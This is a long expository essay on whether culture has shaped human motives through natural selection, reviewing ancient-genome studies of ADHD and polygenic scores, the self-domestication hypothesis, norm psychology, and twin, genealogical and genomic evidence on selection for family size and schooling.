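ADHD has attracted more evolutionary theories than most disorders. According to the best known, the hunter-farmer theory, restlessness and rapidly shifting attention helped hunters but became a disadvantage once people took up farming. If so, risk alleles should have become more common before farming, and people with more hunter-gatherer ancestry should carry more of them.

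Esteller-Cucala, Maceda and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic analysis of the natural history of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, tested this with three sets of ancient genomes, from 16, 84 and 151 people. In all three, alleles linked with ADHD became less common over time, although the trend in the smallest set was not significant by their main test. The decline seemed to have begun tens of thousands of years before farming. People with more hunter-gatherer ancestry did not have more of the risk alleles. Both results count against the hunter-farmer theory.

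But the estimated decline is too large to believe. Esteller-Cucala and colleagues calculated from the 16 oldest genomes that the average risk allele had fallen in frequency by 12 percentage points over about 45,000 years. If 1,000 independent alleles with equal effects had fallen by that much on average, the average polygenic score would have dropped by more than ten standard deviations. Their list included every allele linked with ADHD at the lenient 1% significance level, so many of the alleles probably have no effect on attention.

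The researchers tested whether the decline depended on the link with ADHD by randomly changing which allele at each site counted as the risk allele. The observed decline was stronger than in most of the randomized versions. But this test would not remove errors from stratification in the original GWAS, and ADHD is especially prone to such errors.

Irving-Pease and colleagues traced segments of DNA in more than 400,000 British people to different ancient populations, then estimated the polygenic scores a person descended entirely from each population would have. Scores for anxiety, guilty feelings and irritability were highest for ancestry from early farmers and lowest for ancestry from the hunter-gatherers of western Europe and the Caucasus.

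This result is a difference between ancestries, not a change over time, so it doesn't show that farming made people more anxious. The difference could have arisen by chance before anyone farmed. The same British people supplied both the estimates and the DNA, so the method avoids applying British estimates to a foreign population. But farmer ancestry is most common in southern and eastern England, so regional differences in how people answer questions about their mood could have contributed to the result.

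### Traits closest to drives

Akbari and colleagues highlight no trend in a direct measure of a drive, such as sexual desire, sociability or the wish for children. The scores for body fat and smoking come closest, because appetite affects body fat and the response to a rewarding drug affects smoking.

Akbari and colleagues think the fall in the body-fat score could fit the "thrifty genes" hypothesis, which holds that storing fat helped hunter-gatherers survive shortages but became harmful after people began to produce food. Early farmers' skeletons show signs of poor nutrition, which seems to contradict this. Reich answers that fat gained after a successful hunt could keep someone alive for two weeks, but not until a famine three years later. Even if this is correct, it concerns fat storage rather than hunger.

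Smoking cannot have been the target of selection, because tobacco reached Europe from the Americas only about 500 years ago. The alleles linked to smoking may affect how people respond to rewards in general, or they may overlap with those linked to schooling. The evidence is weaker than for schooling, since the smoking score did not pass all three tests when the effects came from comparisons within families.

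The 34 traits with family data also include ADHD and the number of children a person has. Neither passed all three tests, even when the tests used effect estimates from ordinary GWAS of the same participants. The ADHD result provides very little information, because the data contained almost no detectable genetic influence on the disorder.

The lack of a trend for number of children is more interesting, because alleles that increase the number of surviving children should spread by definition. One possible reason is that the alleles linked with larger families today did not have that effect before contraception.

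A simpler explanation is that the score is too inaccurate. If a score captures a tenth of the genetic influence on a trait, its correlation with the full genetic disposition is about 0.32. A real change of one standard deviation in that disposition would then appear as a change of only 0.32 standard deviations in the score. In the main analysis by Akbari and colleagues, a score usually had to change by about 0.5 standard deviations to count as significant. Selection could therefore have changed a poorly measured drive as much as it changed the schooling score, and these tests would probably have missed it.

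## Comparisons with apes, fossils and archaic humans: social motives

The strongest case that culture changed human motives concerns the time before farming. Some researchers argue that living under shared rules for hundreds of thousands of years made people more cooperative and less violent by nature. If so, nearly everyone today carries the alleles responsible, so researchers have to compare people with chimpanzees, fossils, and the DNA of Neanderthals and Denisovans, archaic humans whose ancestors separated from ours between 400,000 and 700,000 years ago.

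Even weak selection can change a trait substantially over 300,000 years, or about 10,700 generations. In the earlier example of selection that often reversed direction, a polygenic trait rose by only 0.07 standard deviations in 10,000 years. At that rate, it would rise by about two standard deviations in 300,000 years if new mutations replaced lost variation. The average person would then score higher than about 98% of the original population.

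There are three main accounts of how culture could have caused such a change. They overlap, and some researchers combine them.

| Account | Cultural practice | Who left more descendants | Motives that should have evolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tribal social instincts | Rules for cooperation, which spread as groups compete | People who learned the rules and avoided punishment | Loyalty beyond the family, shame, willingness to punish |
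| Norm psychology | Accumulated customs, later enforced by the community | People who quickly noticed and adopted local standards | Wanting to follow norms for their own sake, guilt, anger at violators |
| Self-domestication | Planned killing of violent bullies | Men who were slower to lash out | Less aggression when provoked, more concern for reputation |

### Loyalty to the tribe

Darwin suggested that loyalty and courage spread because tribes with more loyal and courageous members defeated other tribes. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, explain why this kind of selection between groups works poorly on genes. People move between groups, which keeps the groups genetically similar, and within each group selfish members tend to do better than those who make sacrifices for others. Cultural differences between groups are more durable. If newcomers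 copy the majority and the group punishes those who don't, migrants give up their old customs, so migration mixes the groups' genes much more than their customs.

Wars between small societies can spread the winners' customs while the losers' genes survive among the winners. In highland New Guinea, defeated clans often broke up, but most of their members survived and joined other clans. In southern Sudan, marriage payments helped the Nuer maintain larger tribes than the neighbouring Dinka, and so raise larger forces. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the 19th and early 20th centuries, and many Dinka families became part of Nuer tribes.

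Once a group has rules, genetic change comes from selection within the group. People who cannot control their aggression risk exile or execution, and people who embarrass their families have trouble finding a partner. Alleles that make people feel shame or learn rules more easily should therefore spread. A population with more of these alleles can sustain more demanding rules, which strengthens the selection.

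Richerson and colleagues think gene–culture coevolution led to larger and more cooperative societies over about the past 250,000 years. But they think genetic changes in social instincts over the past 10,000 years have been insignificant, and that states and other large societies depend on institutions that work around instincts suited to tribes. So even these supporters of the idea do not expect farming to have changed social motives much.

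Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, objects that success in war does not depend on peace within the group. Chimpanzees have violent top-ranking males and also make lethal attacks on their neighbours. Human societies with more war also tend to have more violence between individuals. Wrangham also knew of no documented case in which competition between cultural groups had led to genetic change. The Nuer expansion is not such a case, because it shows only that a custom spread. The objection about war matters less if punishment within groups caused the selection, since groups can punish people whether or not they fight their neighbours.

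### A disposition to follow rules

A norm is a learned standard of behaviour that a community shares and enforces. In *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* (2011), Chudek and Henrich propose that humans evolved a norm psychology, a set of mental mechanisms and motives for learning norms, following them and responding to violations.

Some researchers think the human motivation to follow and enforce norms evolved in two stages. Once our ancestors depended on accumulated knowledge, such as which plants are poisonous, selection favoured people who were good at learning from others. They tended to copy the majority and the successful, which made members of a group more alike and put anyone who differed at a disadvantage. Someone who used the wrong gesture for a snake, or went to the wrong place at the start of a season, lost the benefits of coordination.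 Later, groups began to enforce their standards through reputation and punishment. Selection then favoured people who felt ashamed at the thought of breaking a norm, made amends out of guilt when they broke one, and condemned others who did.

A norm psychology differs from a general instinct for kindness. Chudek and Henrich point out that in mathematical models, punishment and reputation can sustain almost any costly behaviour once it is common, whether or not it helps anyone. People with a norm psychology should therefore care about food taboos and dress as well as sharing. This fits the variety of human societies, in which some groups cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others with the same environment and technology cooperate only in house-building and rituals. Such variety is evidence that people learn which norms to follow, but it does not show that they inherit a special wish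 to follow them.

Learning could also have weakened selection for shame. If children with little natural shame quickly learned what led to punishment, they may have avoided punishment almost as well as everyone else.

In a mathematical model, Gintis (2004) assumes that a single place in the genome controls the capacity to internalise norms, meaning to follow them for their own sake. If internalising norms usually raises fitness, the allele for it persists, and people may then also internalise some norms that do them more harm than good. Of the alleles proposed in the literature to affect motives, this hypothetical one is the closest equivalent to the lactase persistence allele. No one has found such an allele, and finding one would be surprising because behavioural traits are highly polygenic.

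### Children and chimpanzees

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about a third of the time. So young children are particularly better at learning from others, not just more intelligent in general.

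Children also copy actions that serve no practical purpose, a tendency psychologists call overimitation. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward from a puzzle box, and included some useless steps. When the box was opaque, both species copied the useless steps. When it was transparent and the steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children still copied them.

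An experiment by Daniel Haun, Yvonne Rekers and Michael Tomasello (2014) comes closer to testing a motive. Two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans each learned one way to solve a problem, then watched several peers use another. The children switched to their peers' method about half the time, while the apes almost never did. In a follow-up, children switched much more often when their peers were still present, which suggests that they partly wanted to fit in.

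Adults also differ from apes in how they respond to inequality. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, reviews experiments in which only humans tended to give up personal gain for the sake of equality. Apes and monkeys sometimes seem to object to unfair treatment, but other motives, such as trying to influence the experimenter, can explain their behaviour.

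The humans and apes in these experiments have had very different upbringings. A two-year-old child has already had two years of teaching and praise from other people, so chimpanzees raised by humans are a useful check. According to Richerson and colleagues, these chimpanzees learn many human behaviours but keep many chimpanzee ones, and they cannot take part in a community as full members. This is good evidence that inherited differences matter, but it doesn't identify which ones. A chimpanzee that wanted to conform could still fail to fit into human society because it lacked language or patience.

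### Heyes's alternative

Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that the special part of norm psychology comes from culture, not genes. Heyes calls mental skills that people acquire from culture cognitive gadgets. Reading is the clearest example, and it shows that a skill can look innate when it is not. Skilled readers recognise words quickly and automatically, and part of the brain becomes specialised for the task, yet writing is far too recent for humans to have evolved genes for reading.

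Heyes divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary, and argues that the inherited processes behind it are general ones, such as learning from reward, that serve many purposes in many species. A child who gets smiles for sharing and frowns for grabbing learns to share much as a dog learns to sit. Children then learn the explicit idea of a rule from the people around them, who explain, complain and justify themselves. Heyes has made a similar argument about imitation, that babies learn to connect the sight of an action with the feeling of doing it, for example when adults imitate them.

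If Heyes is right, culture could have given humans new social motives without any selection for alleles specific to norms. The results with children would then be evidence of how culture affects a developing mind. Reward could explain even overimitation, in which children copy steps that do nothing to open the box. Adults often reward children for copying them, and a child may have learned that copying is usually a good idea.

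In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes suggests that genetic evolution made humans more socially tolerant than apes, more attentive to other people and better at learning in general. The disagreement is therefore largely about how specific the inherited differences are. In a reply, Westra and Andrews (2023) are broadly sympathetic to the criticism and the alternative, but think that an even wider range of processes contributes to norms.

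It would help to study children in societies where adults seldom praise or correct them. If those children were much slower to conform, that would support Heyes's account, but if they conformed just as early and strongly, an inherited motive would be more likely.

### Killing the bully

Wrangham's account concerns reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to a threat or challenge, rather than proactive aggression, which is planned. In one comparison, fights between two individuals were 100 to 1,000 times less frequent among humans than among chimpanzees or bonobos. Yet humans are good at planned killing, and Wrangham thinks it made them less hot-tempered.

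In most primate species that live in groups with several males, one male becomes dominant by fighting and tends to father the most offspring. Once our ancestors had enough language to conspire, weaker men could agree on a victim and ambush him at little risk to themselves. Men who met every challenge with violence then lost their advantage. Building on work by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, Wrangham argues that cheats, troublemakers and people who defied custom faced the same threat. Selection would therefore also have favoured conformity and concern for one's reputation.

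Anthropologists have recorded capital punishment among mobile hunter-gatherers on every continent where such societies existed, and bullies were common victims. Chimpanzees also gang up on members of their own group, so Wrangham examined 13 severe attacks on adult males to see whether these attacks also removed bullies. Alpha males were among the attackers in six cases and were the victims in three. Whoever led the attack always held the top rank afterwards, so gang attacks among chimpanzees seem to help bullies rather than remove them. The attacks also showed little sign of planning. In four of the five cases observed from the start, the victim had walked up to his attackers.

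Even rare executions could have reduced aggression. If groups killed the most aggressive 1% of men in each generation before they had children, the average aggression of the remaining men would be about 0.027 standard deviations lower. Since women would not be under this selection, the selection differential (S) averaged over both sexes would be about 0.013. With a heritability of 0.2, average aggression would fall by one standard deviation in roughly 10,000 years.

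By the same calculation, other pressures could easily cancel the effect. If each additional standard deviation of aggression gave the men who escaped execution 3% more children, average aggression would not fall at all. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham's admission that it is impossible to quantify past execution rates or the selection they caused. Wrangham also acknowledges that nobody has properly modelled when subordinates gain from killing an alpha male.

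It is also uncertain when language began. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, notes that some researchers think it may have begun as brains grew larger in the Middle Pleistocene (about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago), while others put it as late as 50,000 years ago. Neanderthals made beads and used tools much like those of early modern humans, so they may have had language. If they did, language-based conspiracy does not explain why only our species appears to have become tamer.

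Fossils provide little direct evidence about fighting. In one study, about 5% of both modern human and Neanderthal specimens had skull injuries, which does not suggest that modern humans fought less. But only 21 specimens had such injuries, and hunting accidents can leave similar marks.

### Smaller brows and shorter faces

Robert Cieri and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in facial shape. Testosterone promotes a heavy brow ridge and a long upper face, so a change in these features could indicate a change in the hormone's effects. According to Duke Today's *Society Bloomed With Gentler Personalities and More Feminine Faces* (2014), they compared 13 modern human skulls more than 80,000 years old, 41 that were 10,000 to 38,000 years old, and 1,367 from the 20th century.

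Human brow ridges became smaller and upper faces shorter. In *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity* (2014), Cieri and colleagues attribute these changes to lower testosterone or fewer receptors for it, and conclude that people had evolved to be more tolerant of one another. Greater tolerance would have let them live closer together and exchange more ideas.

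The sample for the earliest period is small, at thirteen skulls, and the interpretation infers hormone levels from bone and temperament from hormone levels, both of which are uncertain inferences. Wrangham cites evidence that men with narrower faces today tend to be less reactively aggressive. But this tendency is weak and does not establish why faces changed over 100,000 years. Softer food, for example, could also have contributed to smaller faces.

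Researchers date the change differently, and infer different causes, depending on which fossils they emphasise. Cieri and colleagues linked the change to the spread of art and advanced tools about 50,000 years ago. Wrangham thinks it began before 300,000 years ago, because fossils of about that age from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco already have short faces and small teeth. McCall points out that the reduction continued among modern humans and seems to have accelerated towards the present, which the arrival of language alone would not explain.

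McCall proposes that population density changed how hard men competed for partners. In data on recent hunter-gatherers, density had by far the strongest relationship with mating systems. Wrangham had earlier objected to explanations based on density, because genetic evidence suggests that the human population shrank for much of the past 200,000 years.

### What tame foxes can show

The argument from faces depends heavily on evidence from domestic animals. Compared with their wild relatives, many have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains, and some have floppy ears or white patches. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness towards people, and several of these traits reportedly appeared within 20 years. If selection for tameness shortens the face, a shorter human face could be a sign that humans became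 tamer too.

One explanation for the connection involves the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that migrate through the body and help form the face, pigment cells and the adrenal glands, which produce stress hormones. A slight shortage of these cells might make an animal less reactive and also change its appearance.

Both the syndrome and this explanation have critics. Lord and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers had defined the syndrome too loosely to show that it exists. They also traced Belyaev's foxes to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had been selecting foxes for decades, and found that some traits attributed to his experiment predated it. Johnsson and colleagues emphasise that the traits vary greatly between species and that little direct evidence links them genetically. McCall also describes work by Gleeson and Wilson, who accept the syndrome but think it results from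 changes in mating under human influence. If they are right, a shorter face would not be evidence of selection for tameness.

Wrangham replies that the traits only have to occur together more often than expected by chance, and cites signs of change in neural crest genes in cats, horses, dogs and other domestic animals. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* (2025) acknowledges that both the syndrome and the role of the neural crest are disputed, but defends human self-domestication on the grounds that humans have so many of the traits. That defence is weaker if the traits have several unrelated causes.

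Even if humans domesticated themselves, culture may not have been the cause. *Swearing as a catalyst of technological development* (2026) lists changes in foraging, a worsening climate, movement into new territory and shared childcare as possible causes. Wrangham thinks bonobos also became less aggressive, perhaps because they had no gorillas competing with them for food. Females could then stay together and defend one another against males. If something similar happened to our ancestors, they may have become more tolerant for ecological reasons, and culture may have flourished as a result.

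### Genes shared with domestic animals

*Self-domestication in Homo sapiens* (Theofanopoulou, Gastaldon and colleagues, 2017) compared two lists of genes that other studies had found to be under selection. One list had 742 genes in modern humans, identified through comparisons with Neanderthals and Denisovans, and the other had 691 genes in dogs, cats, horses and cattle. The lists shared 41 genes. Random lists of the same lengths would share about 26, and would share 41 or more only about three times in 1,000.

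As a check, they looked at wolves and European bison, the closest wild relatives of dogs and cattle for which suitable data existed. Neither had a significant overlap with humans. Genes under selection in chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans also did not overlap significantly with those in domestic animals. These comparisons make it less likely that the method would find an overlap whichever two species were compared.

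The result is still fragile. Only dogs and cattle had a significant overlap with humans when each domestic animal was tested separately, and no gene appeared on the lists for all four animals and humans. Selection scans also produce false positives. The calculation treats every gene as equally likely to be on a list, but some genes are more likely to appear than others, for example because they are long. The 41 genes also have varied functions. BRAF affects learning and the neural crest, but another gene encodes a bitter-taste receptor. An excess of about 15 genes does not show that selection changed temperament in humans.

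### The BAZ1B experiments

Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, tested the neural crest explanation in human cells. They studied Williams syndrome, in which people lack one copy of a group of 28 genes, have distinctive faces and are often unusually friendly. An extra copy of the same genes tends to have the opposite effects on the face and sociability.

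The researchers focused on one of these genes, BAZ1B, which helps control the activity of other genes. They grew 11 lines of neural crest cells from people with the syndrome, the duplication or neither. They then reduced BAZ1B's activity by about 40% or 70%. The activity of 448 other genes rose or fell with it, including some that affect face shape.

Zanella and colleagues next compared the genes that responded to BAZ1B with genes that differ between modern and archaic humans. The most significant overlap was with genes whose regulatory DNA, which controls when and how strongly genes are active, has many changes found in nearly all modern humans. They concluded that BAZ1B helped shape the modern human face, and described their results as the first empirical validation of the self-domestication hypothesis.

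The evidence that BAZ1B affects the face is much better than the evidence that it affects social motives. One patient whose missing DNA did not include BAZ1B had much milder facial features than is usual in Williams syndrome. But the experiments measured cells, not behaviour, and the friendliness of people with the syndrome could come from the loss of other genes. One candidate is GTF2I, because variants in it and related genes have been linked to extreme sociability in dogs.

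The effect on neural crest cells was also inconsistent. Reducing BAZ1B slowed cells with the duplication but sped up cells from people with Williams syndrome. Wrangham interprets the study as showing that neural crest cells form and migrate more slowly in modern humans than they would have in Neanderthals. The experiments included no cells with the Neanderthal version of the gene, so they did not test this comparison directly.

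### The missing link between practice and motive

Human social motives differ from those of other apes, and the failure of human-reared chimpanzees to fit into human society suggests that part of the difference is genetic. But nobody has identified an allele that links a cultural practice to one of these motives the way the lactase allele links dairying to digestion. BAZ1B is the closest candidate, but researchers have not shown that it affects motives in the general population, and it does not clearly correspond to any cultural practice.

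The practices are much harder to trace than dairying, which leaves milk fat in pottery. An agreement to kill a bully leaves nothing behind, and ancient DNA is too scarce to follow alleles through the past 300,000 years as researchers have followed the lactase allele through the past 10,000. Richerson and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the full extent of culture's effects on genes in the deeper past was unknown, although theory and some evidence suggested that the effects were profound. Later work on genes and cells has not changed that assessment much for social motives.

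The effects of the alleles are hard to measure too. Researchers can compare adults who have the lactase allele with adults who do not, but everyone alive may have the alleles that made humans more sociable. Neanderthal DNA in living people partly solves this problem. It makes up about 2% of the genome of people with ancestry from outside Africa, and different people have different pieces, so researchers can test whether a given piece affects behaviour. But the changes of most interest are those that nearly everyone shares, and at those places in the genome the Neanderthal version is rare or absent.

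## Birth records and genotypes of living people: selection on having children

Researchers can count births in recent generations, whereas they can only guess who left the most descendants 100,000 years ago. If selection is correcting any human motive, the wish for children is the most likely one, because it is the motive most closely tied to genetic fitness and because contraception has done more than any other practice to separate sex from reproduction.

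Selection is clearly acting on how many children people have. But most of the variants found so far seem to affect this number through the reproductive system or the age at which people start a family, and nobody has yet shown that the wish for children is getting stronger.

### Danish twins and the heritability of family size

Identical twins share all their alleles and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike in how many children they have, genes are probably part of the reason. Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (*Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, 1999) compared the two kinds of twins among Danes born in 1870–1910 and 1953–64. Genes accounted for about 30% to 50% of the variation in number of children among women born in 1880–90 and after 1955, but much less among women born before 1880 or between those periods.

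The women born in the 1880s had their children during the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones. Kohler and colleagues argue that genes influence fertility most when people control it deliberately and have fairly equal opportunities. When couples could not limit births, the number of children depended mainly on when a woman married and how easily she conceived, so a weak wish for children made little difference. Contraception let people act on that wish and, if this argument is right, exposed the wish for children to selection.

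A study of Danish twins born from 1953 to 1959 supports this interpretation. Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, found a moderate genetic influence on the number of children and a stronger one on the age at which people first tried to conceive. Infertility can delay a birth but not the decision to start trying. That decision depends on finding a partner and finishing school as well as on wanting children.

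The Danish results might reflect only a change in total variation. *The Biodemography of Fertility* points out that such a change can alter heritability, which is the genetic variance divided by the total variance. Suppose genes contribute 0.4 to a total variance of 4, a heritability of 10%. If nearly everyone then has one to three children and the total falls to 1.6, heritability rises to 25%, even though the genetic contribution is still 0.4. The low estimates for women born after 1890 are also hard for Kohler and colleagues to explain, because people continued to limit family size.

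Other methods give lower figures. Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, tested whether unrelated women in Britain and the Netherlands who shared more alleles had more similar numbers of children. Common variants explained about 10% of the variation. This method misses rare variants, so it probably underestimates genetic influence. Twin studies may overestimate it if identical twins influence each other's decisions more than fraternal twins do. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 15% from a study of intervals between births.

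The geneticist Ronald Fisher had already estimated the heritability of fertility in 1930. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that Fisher found a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had had. He inferred a heritability of 0.4. The second figure is about half the first, as genetic inheritance predicts. If daughters had only copied their mothers' family size, the grandmother's influence should have been 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.04. But a religion that stayed in the family for generations could also produce the figure of 0.11.

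Collins and Page also cite an American study that found heritabilities of 0.24 to 0.76 for measures of how many children people desired, considered ideal or expected to have. These measures come closest to capturing the drive to have children, and their heritabilities suggest that people differ genetically in it and that selection can therefore act on it.

### Earlier births on Île aux Coudres

The best evidence that selection can change reproductive behaviour within a few generations comes from a population without birth control. Thirty families settled Île aux Coudres, an island in the St Lawrence River in Quebec, between 1720 and 1773. *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection* (Milot, Mayer and colleagues, 2011) used church registers to reconstruct the family trees and childbearing histories of women who married there between 1800 and 1939.

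Over those 140 years, women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22. Women who started having children earlier had larger families, so selection favoured earlier first births. The islanders differed little in wealth, education or religion, which makes it easier to separate the effects of genes from those of circumstances.

Milot and colleagues used information on relatives to estimate each woman's breeding value, the summed effect of her alleles on her age at first birth. They analysed the data in two ways, because long gaps between births could mean either low fertility or time spent away from the island.

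| | Gaps treated as low fertility | Families with long gaps left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 572 | 363 |
| Heritability of age at first birth | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Genetic change over the period | 2.95 years earlier | 1.74 years earlier |
| Probability of so large a trend from drift alone | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The larger estimate is about 0.7 of the trait's standard deviation in five generations, well over 100 times as fast as the change in the earlier example with 1,000 alleles. Newswire.ca's *Study published in Nature Communications*, which announced follow-up research on the island, attributes only one third of the four-year fall to genetic change.

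Better food is another possible cause, because well-nourished girls mature earlier. Families may also have passed on customs about when to marry, and the effects of such customs are hard to distinguish from those of an allele. Milot and colleagues estimated that a shared home had almost no effect, and their statistical model allowed for changes over time from other causes. The age at marriage also stayed the same in the rest of rural Quebec and rose in the towns, which supports their case.

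It is unclear why women had their first child earlier. They usually had it about 14 to 18 months after marrying, so age at first birth was close to age at marriage. Alleles that led to earlier marriage could have made women mature sooner, appeal more to suitors or want a family more. The island data therefore show that selection can be fast, but not that it changed motivation.

### Variants linked with family size

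Geneticists can also look for alleles associated with how many children people have. In 2016 Barban and colleagues combined genome-wide association studies of this number, covering 343,072 people. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* reports that they found only three main places in the genome associated with it. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* gives a total of 12 when age at first birth is included.

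*Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023) used data from 785,604 people of European ancestry, more than twice as many as the earlier study, and found 43 places in the genome associated with either the number of children or childlessness. These places are known to affect the timing of puberty, sex hormone regulation, age at menopause and endometriosis, a painful disease that can cause infertility. Variants of one gene, ARHGAP27, increased the number of children but shortened the reproductive lifespan.

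Another of the strongest signals was at the FADS genes, which help people use the fats in plants. So even when geneticists searched directly for alleles that affect family size, they found genes involved in metabolism.

Almost everything on this list concerns the body, but the list is a biased sample. Geneticists find the variants with the largest effects first, and a variant that alters a hormone is likely to have a larger effect than one that makes people slightly fonder of babies. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about the thousands of variants not yet found.

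Their combined effect also seems to involve behaviour. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* reports that the polygenic scores for family size and age at first birth correlate mostly with behavioural and reproductive traits, and that people with a higher score for family size tend to have less schooling.

Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, describe several ways genes could affect family size. Some genes would affect the body, such as the ability to conceive or looks that attract a partner early. Others would influence conscious plans, as when people who expect to do well at school postpone having a family. Genes could also affect motives that people don't notice, such as how much they enjoy looking after a child. In a GWAS, alleles that raise fertility in any of these ways would all appear as alleles for having more children.

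*Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* gives a reason to think that the ability to conceive is a minor part of the inheritance of family size. Differences in that ability should have had their greatest effect before contraception, yet researchers have not found that parents passed the ability on to their children. Motives may therefore explain more of the inheritance, but so may schooling and timing.

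### Schooling and early births in Iceland

The clearest case of present-day selection on a trait linked with behaviour comes from Iceland. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a genetic schooling score for 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975 and used a national genealogy to count their children. The score was based on studies that excluded Icelanders.

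Women whose score was one standard deviation above average had 0.084 fewer children, or about 3% fewer than the average of 2.84. They also had their first child 0.59 years later. Men with similarly high scores had 0.054 fewer children and became fathers 0.44 years later.

Nearly all the difference came from early births. When Kong and colleagues excluded children born to women aged 21 or younger and to men aged 22 or younger, the score had no relationship with family size. High-scoring women had fewer children in their twenties than other women did and made up for it after 30, but they never made up for having had fewer children by 21.

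Time at school does not explain the result. Among women who left school after the compulsory ten years, those with higher scores still had fewer children. Among men with the same score, those with more education had slightly more children, although higher scores went with fewer children. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards.

If they are right, selection is acting on a motivational trait, favouring people who are less inclined to wait rather than people with a stronger wish for children. This resembles the outcome in which alleles for carelessness with contraception spread more easily than alleles for wanting a family. But early births were not necessarily accidents. Many young Icelanders in the middle of the century may have wanted children at 20, and the genealogy does not record their intentions.

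Kong and colleagues calculated from births alone that the average score should fall by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. About a sixth of this fall comes from longer generations, because people who have children later pass on their alleles more slowly. The observed fall was similar among people born since 1940, at 0.012. It was 0.018 among everyone born since 1910, but that figure is too high because the oldest volunteers had unusually high scores, as people with high scores live longer.

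The schooling score's decline, at a rate of 0.010, is about 16 times as fast as its long-term rise in ancient West Eurasia. If it continued, it would reverse 10,000 years of change in about 630 years. Kong and colleagues think the full genetic disposition may be declining two to three times faster than the score, which captures only 3.74% of the variation in schooling.

Kong and colleagues corrected for ancestry but compared people from different families, so some of the association they found between alleles for more schooling and having fewer children could reflect family background. The direction of the association is more certain than its size, because a study of about 20,000 Americans born between 1931 and 1953 also found an association in the same direction.

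Culture has changed average IQ far more than selection has. Kong and colleagues extrapolate that genetic change might lower it by 0.3 points per decade. Measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade in the mid-twentieth century because living conditions changed.

### A worked example with Fisher's theorem

How quickly could selection raise birth rates? Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection states that selection raises mean fitness each generation by its additive genetic variance divided by its mean:

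increase in mean fitness = V_A / mean fitness

The formula follows from the breeder's equation, R = h² × S, when the trait is the number of children. If half the population has one child and half has two, the average is 1.5. Two thirds of the children come from two-child families, so the average among parents, counting each parent once per child, is 1.67. The selection differential, S, is the difference between these averages, 0.17. In general, S equals the variance in family size divided by its mean, and multiplying S by the heritability, h², replaces that variance with V_A.

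Suppose that people have 1.5 surviving children on average and that V_A is 0.15. In the first generation, the average rises by 0.15 / 1.5, or 0.1 of a child. The next increase is slightly smaller because the average is now 1.6. Over seven generations, or about 200 years, the average goes from 1.5 to 1.60, 1.69, 1.78, 1.87, 1.95, 2.02 and 2.10, which is roughly the level at which a population replaces itself.

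An additive genetic variance (V_A) of 0.15 is cautious but realistic. If the total variance in family size about equals the mean, this corresponds to a heritability of 10%, which is what Tropf and colleagues found for common variants.

Genetic variance in fitness can persist under selection because new mutations add variance and a new environment can make old differences matter. The theorem is commonly misread to mean that selection should have used up all of this variance. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* attributes a lack of research on genes and reproduction to this mistake. On Île aux Coudres, the heritability of the number of surviving children was only 4% or less, about what one would expect where people had not yet begun to limit their families.

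The theorem covers only the change that selection causes while each allele's effect on fitness stays the same. The example holds only if, for 200 years, the same alleles lead to larger families and nothing else lowers the birth rate.

### Forecasts of a rebound

Some researchers expect selection to reverse the fall in birth rates. Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, criticise demographers for assuming that the fall is irreversible. They argue that fertility could rise again because it is partly influenced by genes and also responds to social and ecological conditions.

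Collins and Page used the idea to forecast birth rates to 2100. The United Nations assumes that once a country has completed the demographic transition, its birth rate will fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation and a heritability of 0.3. The table gives their median forecasts of children per woman at the end of the century.

| Region | UN method | With heritable fertility |
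| --- | --- | --- |
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

World population reaches 12.4 billion in their model, compared with 11.3 billion under the UN method.

Their rebound is much faster than the one in the worked example. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so S is one child whatever the birth rate. With a heritability of 0.3, the birth rate then rises by 0.3 children per generation. A country with 1.5 children per woman would get back to 2.1 in two generations instead of seven. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the true heritability is closer to the estimates from twins or to those from unrelated people.

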